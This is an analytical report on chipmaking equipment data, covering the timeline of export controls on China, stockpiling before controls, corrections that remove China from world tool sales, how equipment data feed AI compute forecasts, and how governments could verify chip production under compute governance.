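SEMI's mid-2025 forecast for that year was too low partly because it expected Chinese purchases to fall from their 2024 record, but they stayed almost level. China has bought more chipmaking equipment than any other region every year since 2020, although it cannot buy the EUV machines used for the leading AI chips. Its purchases depend on what governments allow and on what Chinese chipmakers fear governments will ban next. World totals that include China are therefore a distorted guide to AI compute.

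### The controls in date order

The main toolmakers are in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so China loses access to a type of tool only if all the governments with companies producing it agree to restrict it. The table lists the main rules by the date they took effect.

| In force | Government | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines. The government let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse |
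| October 2022 | United States | American tools, parts and staff for Chinese fabs making logic at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 or below, or NAND with 128 layers or more |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion DUV machines (ASML's NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools |
| November 2023 | United States | More tools, including two older immersion models when bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
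| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two older models, now under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of tool, HBM, and sales to 140 more organisations |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection tools |
| December 2025 | United States | American tools for Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China, which now need yearly approval |

Some export controls came with more warning than others. The American rules of October 2022 took effect within two weeks of their announcement. The Dutch government announced its rule on immersion lithography machines in March 2023, six months before it took effect, and ASML could ship some machines under existing licences until the end of 2023.

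As of December 2026, the main proposal for new tool controls is the MATCH Act. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April. The Senate bill covers components as well as complete tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its own version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

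The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the US would have to extend its jurisdiction to allied tools built with American technology, according to an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). The bill targets immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported in November.

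In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip measures for that bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Germany, France and four other EU countries oppose the MATCH Act (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). As of 5 December, Congress had not held the final vote, which supporters wanted before the holiday recess (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

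### Buying before a rule takes effect

A chipmaker that expects to lose access to a tool has a reason to buy it early, even with no immediate use for it. This differs from ordinary over-ordering in a shortage because the chipmaker takes delivery. The purchase appears in billings as well as bookings, so waiting for billings data does not remove the distortion.

Chinese purchases rose sharply around the time of the Dutch and Japanese rules. SEMI (2024) reported that China's equipment billings grew 29% in 2023, to $36.6 billion, while South Korea's fell 7% and Taiwan's fell 27%. China's billings grew another 35% in 2024, to $49.6 billion, according to SEMI (2025).

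ASML's sales show the same surge. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. The share fell to 33% in 2025, and in January 2026 ASML's finance chief forecast that it would fall to 20% that year, as Vifflin and Sterling reported for Reuters.

ASML instead attributes the surge to old orders from Chinese customers, whom it had "underserved" before 2022, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Both explanations are plausible for 2023, when customers elsewhere were postponing deliveries and ASML had machines to spare.

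A chipmaker that buys next year's tools this year will need fewer next year, so early buying should be followed by a drop in billings. China's billings fell by only 0.5% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they were 7% higher than a year before, according to SEAJ. This suggests that much of the buying was for real expansion. But the evidence is not conclusive, since each new rule, or rumour of one, gives Chinese chipmakers another reason to buy early.

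The MATCH Act could cause another surge. If it became law at the end of December 2026 and the 150 days started then, they would end around the end of May 2027. Chinese chipmakers would want as many immersion machines as possible before that date, though ASML has few to spare. The threat to maintenance also makes stockpiling less attractive, because a lithography machine soon loses much of its output without spare parts and service.

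The clearest case of early buying is in HBM, one step further down the supply chain. The US published its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required compliance by 31 December. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month. That is enough for 875,000 AI chips with eight stacks each, like Huawei's Ascend 910C. Legal sales to China nearly stopped in 2025, but a forecaster who treated December's shipments as a normal month's demand would have expected the Chinese market to need 84 million stacks that year.

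### Tools for older chips

Most Chinese tool purchases would add little to frontier compute even if every machine were put to use immediately. SEMI attributes China's 2025 spending to mature processes and "select advanced capacity". The ASML machines China can buy are eight generations behind the most advanced, according to Techzine's *ASML bookings nearly double expectations on AI demand*.

These purchases can determine whether the world total rises or falls. Worldwide equipment sales rose by $10.8 billion in 2024, while sales to China rose by about $13 billion, so sales outside China fell. In the second quarter of that year, China accounted for 46% of world billings, according to Asia Economy's *SEMI "Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY"*.

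Older lithography machines can still make advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre processors using only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, by multi-patterning, which builds up a single layer in several passes. An immersion DUV machine sold for making 28-nanometre car chips can therefore also print AI chips, though more slowly and with more defects than newer machines. Forecasters should track Chinese purchases separately rather than exclude them.

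### Orders that Western data miss

Chinese chipmakers are also buying more from Chinese toolmakers, whose orders do not appear in the reports of ASML, Applied Materials, Lam or Tokyo Electron. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Chinese toolmakers had record orders extending into 2027. The orders came from makers of advanced memory, logic and packaging, and benefited suppliers of etch, deposition, cleaning and electroplating tools. Component shortages could delay deliveries.

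TrendForce reported in August, citing the Chinese outlet ijiwei, that domestic suppliers met about 23% of China's equipment demand. The dollar value depends on whether SEMI's figures include those suppliers' sales. SEAJ (2026), which collects the data with SEMI, says that more than 95 equipment companies worldwide contribute, but does not list them in its release. If China's $49.3 billion for 2025 includes all domestic tools, they account for about $11 billion of it. If it includes none, total Chinese spending was about $64 billion, of which domestic toolmakers received nearly $15 billion.

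In the second case, a switch to domestic tools would look like a cut in spending. Suppose Chinese chipmakers keep spending $64 billion a year on equipment but raise the domestic share from 23% to 33%. Recorded sales to China would fall 13%, from $49.3 billion to about $43 billion.

Faster delivery is another reason for the switch to Chinese toolmakers. AMEC, China's leading maker of etch tools, can deliver in about nine months, and Piotech, which makes deposition tools, in about ten. TrendForce put the wait for conventional foreign tools of both kinds at 12 months. Some of this boom's record orders would probably have gone to Chinese toolmakers even without controls.

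### World growth with and without China

The simplest correction is to subtract China from SEMI's and SEAJ's totals. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

without China, 2024: 117.14 − 49.55 = 67.59

without China, 2025: 135.06 − 49.31 = 85.75

growth: 85.75 ÷ 67.59 − 1 = 27%

The published worldwide growth rate was 15%. The next table repeats the calculation for other years and adds a narrower measure, sales to Taiwan and South Korea, where most AI processors and HBM come from. China's 2022 figure, needed for the 2023 growth rates, is calculated from its reported growth in 2023.

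| Period | China's share of world sales | World growth | Growth without China | Growth in Taiwan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34% | −1% | −12% | −18% |
| 2024 | 42% | 10% | −3% | −6% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 27% | 55% |
| First quarter of 2026, on a year before | 30% | 14% | 17% | 20% |

Growth in worldwide equipment purchases rose by only five percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Excluding China, it rose by 30 points, from slightly negative to strongly positive. Chinese purchases had masked both the weakness elsewhere in 2023 and 2024 and most of the recovery.

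ASML's figures support the correction. Its machine sales grew by 12% overall in 2025, but by about 28% outside China. The gap may be wider in 2026. The midpoint of ASML's October forecast is €44.5 billion in total sales. If ASML reaches that and China's share falls from 33% to 20%, sales to China will fall by about a sixth and sales elsewhere will rise by more than 60%. These estimates are approximate because the 33% is a share of machine sales, while the 20% may include services.

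The correction also helps with quarterly data. Evertiq (2025) reported that China's billings rose 28% in the third quarter of 2025, from $11.4 billion to $14.6 billion. World billings rose only about 2%, so billings outside China fell by about 12%. A forecaster looking only at the world total could have mistaken the small rise for steady investment in AI. The fall outside China did not mean the boom had ended, however, because billings outside China rose again in the fourth quarter.

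Equipment sales are a poor predictor of AI compute even after subtracting sales to China. Sales outside China fell in both 2023 and 2024, while sales of AI compute grew quickly because fabs could make the chips with tools they already had. Equipment sales outside China are better evidence of how fast the chipmakers that supply American AI companies are expanding, and therefore of output in 2027 and later.

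It also removes too much, because China's total includes tools for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC fabs there.

### Removing the rest of the older tools

Chipmakers outside China also buy tools for older chips. Leaving out Europe and SEMI's "rest of world" group, where much of the spending is on older processes, raises the 2025 growth rate from 27% to 33%. Counting only Taiwan and South Korea raises it to 55%, but omits TSMC's fabs in Arizona and most of Micron's. Spending on advanced capacity outside China probably grew by between 27% and 55%.

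Forecasters don't need to correct EUV sales for China because no EUV machines are sold there. EUV machines made up €7.4 billion of the €13.2 billion in orders that ASML booked in the last quarter of 2025, according to Techzine. A forecaster with only the total could not have told whether the jump came from AI or from another round of Chinese stockpiling. The EUV figure shows that at least 56% of the orders were for machines China could not buy.

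Orders for immersion machines are harder to interpret because both Chinese chipmakers and makers of AI chips want them. In October 2025 ASML expected weaker Chinese demand to reduce its DUV business in 2026. It later expected to ship about as many immersion machines in 2026 as in 2025. If China took fewer of them, as ASML had forecast, an unchanged total would hide a rise in purchases for advanced fabs elsewhere.

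### Treating stockpiled tools as later capacity

For China itself, the forecaster needs the date when tools start work. In any year:

tools put to work = tools bought + stockpile at the start − stockpile at the end

In this invented example, Chinese chipmakers can put 100 immersion machines to work each year but buy many of them early.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines bought | 130 | 150 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
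| Machines put to work | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stockpile at the end of the year | 30 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

Purchases fall by 73% between the second year and the fifth, but capacity keeps growing at the same rate. A forecaster who ignored the stockpile would expect too much new capacity in the first three years and too little in the last two. The fall in ASML's Chinese sales in 2026 could therefore be consistent with steady growth in Chinese chipmaking capacity.

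Outsiders cannot observe the stockpile directly. It probably consists more of installed machines running below capacity than of machines in crates, because toolmakers' engineers usually install lithography equipment. Chinese chipmakers' utilisation rates are therefore a useful check. If purchases are high while utilisation is falling, some of the new tools are not yet fully used.

### Whether tool purchases predicted China's AI chips

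China's equipment purchases rose by about 74% between 2022 and 2024, and its output of AI chips rose in the following years. Stockpiled components explain much of that output, so the equipment purchases predicted it less well than the timing suggests.

Gregory Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, reported that Huawei used intermediaries to obtain more than 2 million AI chip dies made by TSMC. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so these were enough for up to a million chips before packaging losses. Huawei could combine them with the HBM that Samsung shipped before the deadline, and neither component required a new tool in a Chinese fab.

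Chinese-made dies needed very few of the country's tools. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Yield on the Ascend 910C had risen from about 20% to about 40% in a year, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. Suppose that a wafer holds 80 dies and that each chip uses two. At a yield of 40%, ignoring packaging losses:

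chips per wafer = 80 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 16

wafers needed = 200,000 ÷ 16 = 12,500 a year, or about 1,000 a month

Even if this capacity cost twice as much as TSMC's at 5 nanometres, it would cost about $1.25 billion, less than 3% of what China spent on equipment in 2025. Chinese chipmakers could double their AI capacity without visibly changing the country's total equipment spending. The rise in yield from 20% to 40% would also have doubled the number of working chips per wafer without any new tools.

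Multi-patterning further weakens the link between machines and wafers. If a fab without EUV had to replace each of the 20 or so EUV passes on a 3-nanometre wafer with three DUV exposures, the wafer would need about 110 DUV exposures instead of 50. The same number of DUV machines would process fewer than half as many wafers. The extra exposures also increase the risk of misalignment, which lowers yield, and require more etch and deposition steps. A rise in Chinese orders for these tools may therefore partly reflect how inefficient the process is.

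HBM supply also limits chip output. Huawei would need 1.6 million stacks a year to make 200,000 chips with eight stacks each, so Samsung's December shipment alone could last more than four years. If Chinese companies made a million such chips a year, the shipment would last less than 11 months. After that, output would depend on smuggled memory or Chinese HBM. TrendForce reported that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, planned to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which implied equipment purchases of 35 to 43 billion yuan. Only part of that capacity is likely to make HBM, and stacking the memory has its own yield problems.

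So far, national tool purchases have been a poor predictor of Chinese AI chip output. They may become a better one as the stockpiles of foreign dies and memory run out, because Chinese fabs will have to make the replacements. Even then, purchases by individual companies will be more useful than the national total. SMIC plans to spend more than $8 billion on equipment in 2026, according to TrendForce. That spending and CXMT's purchases are together equivalent to more than a quarter of China's 2025 equipment total. But both companies also make non-AI chips, and the combined figure leaves out fabs that work closely with Huawei.

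### Less output now, more domestic supply later

Supporters of the controls can point to China's low output. Kessler's upper estimate of 200,000 chips for Huawei is less than 3% of the 7.1 million AI chips that the four American designers sold in the first three quarters of 2025. Chinese fabs have spent heavily on equipment but still lack EUV, and the HBM controls cut off their best source of memory. However, Kessler was defending the policy, and his estimate covers only one Chinese company.

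Critics argue that the controls give Chinese toolmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Before 2022, a Chinese chipmaker had little reason to risk its yield on an unproven domestic tool when it could buy a reliable one from Lam or Tokyo Electron. Now it has to consider whether it can still get parts and service for foreign tools. Orders from large fabs give Chinese toolmakers money and production data, which help them improve. On this view, the controls reduce Chinese output for a few years and then lose their effect.

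The evidence for this is strongest in etch, deposition and cleaning, where the record orders are, and much weaker in lithography, which matters most for advanced chips. According to Techzine, a Chinese equivalent of ASML's EUV machines is still far off. China was also subsidising its toolmakers long before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of their growth.

The two views are compatible if domestic suppliers take over the other steps but controls hold back advanced output for as long as lithography is the limit. A forecaster could test this by tracking the domestic share of each type of tool. If the overall share rose from 23% to 40% because of cleaning machines, the effect on AI chips would be small. Even a few working immersion lithography machines from a Chinese supplier would have a large effect.

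The MATCH Act's limits on components could hurt Chinese toolmakers that depend on imported parts, just as they try to fill their record orders. The act could also cost ASML sales, though estimates differ. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which is most of what ASML now sells to China. JPMorgan expects ASML to lose about 10% of its 2028 revenue, according to 葉.

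Neither figure is a good estimate of the effect on AI compute. ASML cannot meet demand for immersion machines in 2026, so it could offer some of the machines meant for China to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Its sales to China would then collapse, but its total sales would fall much less, and the fabs that supply American AI companies would get their machines sooner.

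## What equipment data add to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress often start from compute because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Forecasters then have to estimate how many AI chips will exist, but few public forecasts use data on chipmaking equipment to do so.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (August 2024) examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimated chip supply for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI.

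| Forecast | Assumption about chip supply | Resulting compute | Equipment data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI chip production grows 30–100% a year, limited by packaging and HBM | 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030 (range 20–400 million) | TSMC's capex, but no tool orders |
| Dean, 2025 | Packaging and HBM limit growth in chip production to 65% a year through 2027, then wafers limit it to about 25% | 100 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2027 | None |
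| *GATE*, 2025 | The faster compute expands, the more each unit costs | Depends on the user's settings | Fab construction times |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | EUV tools slow the growth of compute to 25% a year by 2031 | About 370 gigawatts by 2031 | A count of EUV tools |

### How the forecasts have fared

According to the 2024 analysis, training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) would probably be feasible by 2030. That still looks plausible. The largest run in Epoch AI's overview of AI trends, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029.

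The analysis was less accurate about wafers. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capex grew by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%, so Epoch AI reasoned that capex growth of 50% would bring capacity growth of about 27%. This rule is weak because capacity can grow even when spending is flat. Epoch AI projected growth of 5–20% a year for leading-edge wafers, but output rose by 53% in 2025. Epoch AI also expected electricity to limit training before chips did, but by March 2026 Patel thought chips had become the tighter limit.

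Dean forecast that chipmakers would produce 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The four big American designers sold 9.3 million in the first nine months, which suggests about 14 million for the year, so the forecast was probably about a fifth too low. Dean also expected wafers to be plentiful until 2027, because AI chips would use at most about 40% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by then. But designers were moving to 3 nanometres, and wafers for that process ran short in 2026. The combined figure hid this risk, but data on tools and fabs for each process could have shown it.

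*GATE* doesn't assume a fixed growth rate. It makes fast expansion expensive instead. If g is the compute added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost of a unit, relative to its cost without bottlenecks, is

cost multiple = [(1 + a·g)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·g)

With the default exponent, χ, of 4 and the default timescale, a, of two years, adding compute at a rate of 10% of the stock a year raises the unit cost by about a third. At 50% a year, a unit costs 3.75 times as much, and at 100% it costs ten times as much. Ordinary capital such as buildings has an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, so a unit costs only 1.5 times as much at 100%.

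The timescale comes from VerWey's fab construction times. The exponent reflects a judgement that chip supply chains are harder to expand than other industries, and no equipment data support its exact value. It looks too high for the early boom. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At its default settings, the formula implies that this growth would multiply costs more than tenfold. But Dean estimates that the cost of owning an H100-equivalent fell from $50,000 in 2023 to $40,000 in 2024. AI companies could expand cheaply because they were taking capacity from other buyers. The formula may fit better when they have to pay for new fabs.

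Europe 2031 uses tool data mainly as a check. An earlier draft of its *Compute Forecast* took a figure of 300 gigawatts for 2030 from the AI Futures Project and extended the curve to 2031. The published version assumes about 700 EUV tools by 2031, which could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. The forecast requires enough new chips for about 340 gigawatts, roughly 40% of what the tools could make.

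The forecast passes this check easily, but so would a forecast twice as high if AI chips took 80–90% of EUV capacity. The tool count is also out of date. If ASML carries out its July plans and then stops expanding, fabs will have about 755 EUV tools by the end of 2030.

### What the data offer at each horizon

For forecasts of the coming year, data on chips, packaging and memory are more useful than data on tools. Almost any tool that will affect the year's output is already in a fab, so output depends on how chipmakers use it. For example, data on tool orders or deliveries could not have shown the 2026 increase in shipments of Google's AI chips. The computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

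Chip data are also imperfect. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales estimates span a factor of about two, and the estimates count all chips delivered to customers, including some that are not yet running. But chip data measure AI chips directly, while forecasters using tool data have to guess what each tool will make.

Tool deliveries and fab schedules can rule out some forecasts for one to three years ahead. A forecaster in December 2026 can estimate that fabs will start 2027 with about 340 EUV tools and 2028 with about 425, an increase of 25%. If ASML delivered ten fewer tools than planned in 2027, the 2028 total would fall by only about 2%.

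Suppose someone predicts that sales of AI compute will grow 2.5-fold in 2028. If wafer capacity grows by 25%, the other two sources of growth, a larger share of wafers going to AI and more compute per wafer, must together provide a factor of two. In 2025 they provided a factor of about 1.85. Growth of 2.5-fold is possible but would be hard to achieve, especially because AI chips will already be using most 3-nanometre wafers. Fourfold growth would require a factor of 3.2 and is much less plausible.

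Forecasters can also check the same forecast against fab schedules. A year's delay at TSMC's new Tainan fab or its second Arizona fab, both due to reach volume production in 2027, would lower the estimate for 2028 even if every tool arrived on time.

For forecasts more than three years ahead, toolmakers' capacity gives only a loose upper limit, such as Patel's 200 gigawatts a year for 2030. Forecasters can use it to reject extreme claims, but it is little help in judging which of the remaining forecasts is most likely.

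### A trend and a tool limit

How much would a shortage of tools delay AI progress? The following example compares two paths for AI compute. On the first, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024. On the second, they do so through 2027 and then slow down because tools are scarce. The example assumes that:

- companies buy 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which brings the world's stock to 60 million, and no chips are retired;
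- from 2028, on the limited path, wafer capacity grows by 25% a year and compute per wafer by 35%, so sales grow 1.69-fold;
- a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 20 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI estimated, and larger runs need proportionally more;
- the largest AI company has a fifth of the world's AI compute and can devote all of it to one run, with enough money and electricity to do so.

The 25% comes from ASML's July plans for EUV tools and happens to match the rate Dean expected after 2027. The 35% is Dean's estimate of yearly gains in chip efficiency, which is close to the 31% gain in compute per wafer in 2025.

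The table also shows how much of the world's EUV capacity each path would use. The calculation uses Patel's figure of 3.5 tools per gigawatt and Dean's estimate that an H100-equivalent will need 550 watts in 2027.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: stock at year-end (million H100-equivalents) | 148 | 366 | 913 | 2,280 |
| Trend: EUV capacity needed | 50% | 73% | 108% | 166% |
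| Tool limit: stock at year-end (million H100-equivalents) | 148 | 295 | 544 | 965 |
| Tool limit: EUV capacity needed | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |

By the end of 2030, the stock of AI compute is 2.4 times as large on the trend path as on the limited path. But from 2029, the trend path needs more EUV capacity than the world will have. Even if the tools ASML ships from 2026 are 44% faster than those already installed, the trend path needs about 130% of capacity in 2030. Extending the trend to 2030 therefore requires assuming that chip performance per wafer will improve much faster than 35% a year, or that ASML will expand well beyond its July plans.

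The delay depends on the size of the training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, which both paths reach in the summer of 2027, before the limit begins. A run ten times larger requires a billion, which the trend path reaches in early February 2030 and the limited path in late January 2031, almost 12 months later.

Under different assumptions, the delay is shorter but not negligible. If the underlying trend is 2.2-fold a year, which Europe 2031 takes as the current rate, the delay is nine to ten months. If faster tools let wafer capacity grow by 35% a year instead of 25%, it is eight to nine months. These dates are estimates of when one company could have enough chips, not of when it would finish a run or what the resulting model could do.

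### Whether a tool limit would slow AI progress

The delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts. Sales of AI compute increase tenfold in two and a half years if they grow 2.5-fold a year, but take almost four and a half years if they grow 1.69-fold. A shortage that puts sales a year behind by 2030 would therefore put them several years behind by the mid-2030s.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown. A company that needs less than about $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Larger projects have to buy chips and wait for delivery, and the largest need new data centres and fabs, which take years to build. As training runs grow, more of them fall into the slowest category, so higher spending alone can't keep compute growing at its past rate.

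In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt see a shortage of skilled people as the obstacle and conclude that chip manufacturing alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034. This limit is extremely loose, equal to about 30 trillion H100s running for a year, so it matters mainly for forecasts that require enormous amounts of compute. *GATE*, for example, assumes by default that automating every task in the economy would take a training run of about 3 × 10³⁶ "effective" FLOP, a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms. If Negele and colleagues are right, such a run before 2034 would depend heavily on those gains.

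Better algorithms are also the main reason to expect a shorter delay. Studies cited in *GATE* find that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. In the example, the limited path has a little under 60% of the trend path's compute in February 2030. If algorithms improved at that rate on both paths, the limited path would match the trend path's February 2030 capabilities four to six months later, instead of 12 months later.

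However, researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Dean expects the leading AI company to devote 35% of its compute to research experiments by the end of 2027, more than it uses for training runs. A chip shortage would then slow algorithmic progress too, making the delay longer than four to six months.

Better chips would also help, but with wafer capacity growing by 25% a year, compute per wafer would have to double every year to sustain 2.5-fold annual growth. In the largest AI machines, performance per chip has improved 1.6-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Part of that gain came from putting more silicon in each chip, which uses more wafers. Even if compute per wafer improved 1.6-fold a year, the delay would be five to six months.

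The leading company could avoid the delay entirely if it had a larger share of world compute. If its share rose from 20% to 40%, the top of Epoch AI's range for a single developer, it could start the larger run in November 2029, earlier than on the trend path. Its share has room to grow because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That analysis estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the stock that Dean forecast for the end of 2025.

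But a company can double its share only a few times, and each increase leaves less for its rivals and for everyone who uses AI for other purposes. A larger share could bring forward one record training run while most AI developers fell further behind the trend. AI's share of EUV capacity is limited too. It could rise from half to nearly all, but that would double output only once.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) considers compute unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of AI systems with real or apparent minds running by 2050, because chipmakers have met demand for processors for half a century. That is a reasonable expectation over 25 years, since chipmakers can build many generations of fabs in that time. It is a much less safe assumption for a forecast of 2029, because a new fab and its tools can take most of the time until then to start producing chips.

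A limit of this size on the supply of chipmaking tools seems more likely to delay AI progress by months than to stop it, at least until 2030. After that, growth would depend on whether toolmakers had expanded in the meantime.

### Orders and AI spending are not independent evidence

When AI companies plan to spend more, their plans pass down the supply chain to TSMC. Cloud companies' decisions to raise capex and chipmakers' decisions to order tools therefore partly follow from AI companies' plans, so the three together are not separate judgments that AI will keep growing.

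Patel describes a case of this from the third quarter of 2025, when Google asked for more capacity for its AI chips several times in six weeks. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Much of the capacity was for chips that Google planned to sell to Anthropic, which had recognised its own need for compute before Google did. If TSMC then ordered more tools, an observer could have counted Anthropic's contract, Google's chip orders and TSMC's tool orders as three separate signs of demand, though all three came from Anthropic's view of its future revenue.

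The problem is widespread because demand is concentrated. Patel says that Anthropic and OpenAI are the largest customers of all the big cloud companies. Suppliers also change their minds together. For about four months they were reluctant to sign contracts with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, but they became willing again after it raised money. A single funding round can therefore raise forecasts throughout the supply chain.

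Counting the same evidence twice leads to overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI compute will double in 2028, then sees high cloud capex and high tool orders. Each signal is three times as likely if compute is going to double as if it isn't. If the two signals were independent, together they would raise the probability to 90%. If tool orders merely followed capex, the probability should be 75%, the same as from capex alone.

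Compute forecasts share evidence too. Epoch AI and Dean both used TSMC's forecast that AI demand would grow by 50% a year, which reflects what TSMC's customers told it. Dean took the rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI, and Europe 2031 built on Dean's forecast and Patel's tool estimate. Agreement among the four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

Tool orders still add some information, because chipmakers risk their own money and can compare one customer's plans with another's. Orders are most informative when they diverge from AI spending. If cloud companies raised their planned capital spending by half and TSMC left its tool purchases unchanged, TSMC would probably either doubt the plans or lack the clean-room space for more tools. Either would be a reason to lower a forecast.

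Circularity also matters less for forecasts of compute supply than for forecasts of demand. A tool order is weak evidence that AI companies will earn enough to pay for more compute, since it may be based on those companies' own hopes. But once installed, the tool can make chips whether or not those hopes were justified. If AI revenue disappointed in 2028, chipmakers would still have the tools they had bought for the boom, and AI developers could probably buy compute more cheaply. The number of tools ASML can build also depends mostly on its factories and suppliers, so it provides a check on AI companies' plans that orders based on those plans do not.

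## What equipment data can tell compute governance

The number of chipmaking tools limits countries' AI plans as well as companies', so governments could use that number to check on one another. Such checks are part of compute governance, which means using knowledge or control of AI hardware to steer AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware suits this purpose better than data or algorithms, which people can copy almost for free. Governments can find, count and withhold AI chips, and very few companies can make them.

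A regulator or treaty inspector would want to know how much compute is coming, where it will be, who will use it and whether anyone is hiding capacity. Equipment data are most useful for estimating how much is coming. They also show where companies will make chips, but not where the chips will go or who will use them. To look for hidden capacity, inspectors would need to count the tools already in fabs as well as new orders, and they would need a way to estimate how many chips those tools can make.

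### Why EUV tools suit monitoring

Fabs will probably have only about 340 EUV tools at the end of 2026. ASML makes all of them, and each costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs ASML's parts and engineers. A chipmaker could hardly buy one in secret, and ASML would probably notice if a machine it serviced disappeared.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, or about 59,000 for every EUV tool. Inspectors could visit every tool but would have to sample the chips.

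Other tools are more numerous and mostly come from several suppliers, so they are harder to track. Even EUV's advantage could disappear. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, discusses the possibility of making AI chips without today's enormous fabs. It calls this speculative, but such a shift would make production much harder to monitor.

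### What inspectors would count

Most proposals would count chips as they leave the fab. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which every AI chip has an identifier and companies report each transfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material.

A registry would miss "ghost chips" that a fab made but did not report. Sastry and colleagues think such hidden production is unlikely, but suggest that instruments on the tools could measure output, or that inspectors could look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. They concede that knowing who owns chips reveals little about how people use them.

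Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives tools a larger role. Countries would declare their advanced chipmaking machines and their AI chips to an international organisation. If a country understated its machines' output, instruments on the machines or their power supply could reveal the difference. If it hid extra machines in a declared fab, inspectors could find them by comparing the building with its declared design and watching what went in and out. Satellites or toolmakers' sales records might expose a secret fab.

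Baker wanted to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, but does not recommend the scheme as policy. The scheme aims to detect only very large numbers of hidden chips. Countries might also refuse to let inspectors near machines whose designs and settings are secret.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes inspecting fabs to find out how many chips they make and what kind. Inspectors could examine chips partway through production to check for required security features, or stay at the fab permanently. The paper lists fab inspections among the methods that need the host country's cooperation, so they would not find a fab that the country kept secret.

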